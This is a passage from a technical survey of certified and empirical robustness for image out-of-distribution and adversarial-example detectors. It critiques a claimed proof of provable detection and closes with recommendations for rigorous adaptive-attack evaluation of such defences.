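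The guaranteed AUROC of 53.3% is only slightly better than chance, since a detector that gave each input a new random score would keep 50% under any alteration. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, ProoD's guaranteed AUROC on house numbers is only 19.7%, although it reaches 91.5% on unaltered ones. On larger photographs of animals, with flowers, aircraft and cars as OOD images, the guarantees range from 57.5% to 67.4%.

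A deployed detector also needs a threshold, and no method that Meinke and colleagues tested gives a useful guarantee on how many altered OOD images pass that threshold. The guarantee for their method, ProoD, doesn't cover adversarial examples made from in-distribution images, so ProoD can still mistake an altered cat for a dog. Robust training addresses that problem separately.

### A 2026 claim of provable detection

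Kaul and colleagues make the stronger claim that they have proved every adversarial attack creates the mismatch between neighbours that their detector looks for, but their theorems don't establish this.

They measure the mismatch with the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which compares the shapes of two sets of points by matching up the distances within each set. For an attacked image, they prove that the squared distance is at least

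$$2\theta(1-\theta)\,\max(0,\ \gamma - D)^2$$

γ is the gap in feature space between the outermost fraction θ of the neighbours and the rest. $D$ is the largest distance between any two neighbours in the space of rounded pixels. If $D$ is larger than γ, the lower bound is zero, which is uninformative because every distance is at least zero.

The paper illustrates the gap with a value of 3.567. Two CIFAR-10 images that differ by only 0.065 in each of their 3,072 pixel values are 3.6 apart, so the neighbours would have to be nearly alike for the bound to be useful. The paper's upper limit on $D$ doesn't make the bound useful, because that limit includes at least twice the typical distance to the farthest reference image.

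A positive bound for attacked images isn't enough, because it must also exceed the highest value that a clean image can reach. The final theorem defines its margin as the larger of two differences between such a bound and the highest clean value, or as zero if both differences are negative. When the margin is zero, the theorem is still true but guarantees nothing.

Another assumption sets an upper bound on how far an attack can move the features, on average. Proving that attacks are always detectable would require a lower bound, because an attacker who knows the detector would look for the smallest change in the features that still produces a wrong label. Where the paper derives γ explicitly, it subtracts the shift that the attack causes, so that version of the guarantee gets weaker as the attack grows.

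The theorems also cover only the local neighbourhoods, while the full detector measures distances to points across the whole training set as well. With the local measurements alone, its accuracy on four attacks was between 62.5% and 76.2%, compared with 97% to 98% for the full detector. Kaul and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are local and depend on these assumptions.

Detection fell to between 84% and 90% against attackers who knew the design but not the secret rounding bits. A secret key is a legitimate part of a defence if its owner can replace it. Here the key may hide very little, since the detector worked equally well with almost no rounding.

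Tramèr's reduction offers a rough check on these results, though it assumes an attacker who knows the bits. Suppose the budget was 8/255 and the classifier mislabels 5% of clean images. The detector's 97.8% accuracy on PGD, with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, would then imply a classifier with about 91% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 79% for the best classifier in 2021. If the 84% against informed attackers is also an accuracy, it implies only 63%, which is unremarkable and makes that result more believable than the one on PGD.

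### Judging an evaluation

Croce and colleagues end with recommendations for testing defences that run an optimisation for each input. Most of them carry over to detectors with input preprocessing:

- The attacker should know the network, the score, the temperature, ε and τ, and should aim for a wrong label that the detector accepts. For OOD detection, the attacker should also alter the OOD images. If the defence has a secret, the paper should report what happens when the secret leaks.
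- Certain results suggest that the gradient has failed. A one-step attack shouldn't beat one with many steps, and an attack designed for the defence shouldn't do worse than one that ignores it.
- At least one attack should use only scores, and another only the accept-or-reject decision and the label. If these succeed where gradient attacks fail, the defence has hidden the gradient without removing the weakness.
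- Adversarial examples computed on the undefended network belong in the test too. The altered images should stay in the set even if they didn't fool that network, because the defence might change their labels.
- If the defence is random, the attack should average over many runs, or the researchers should also test with the randomness fixed.
- The comparison should include the same network without the defence, under the strongest attack known for it. For a detector, rejected clean images count as errors, and the best ordinary classifier at half the budget shows whether the claim is plausible.
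- The cost should appear next to the robust accuracy. A slow defence is expensive to attack as well as to run, so researchers may give up on the attack too early. A defence that takes 46 times as long should also have to beat a robustly trained network that needs only one forward pass.
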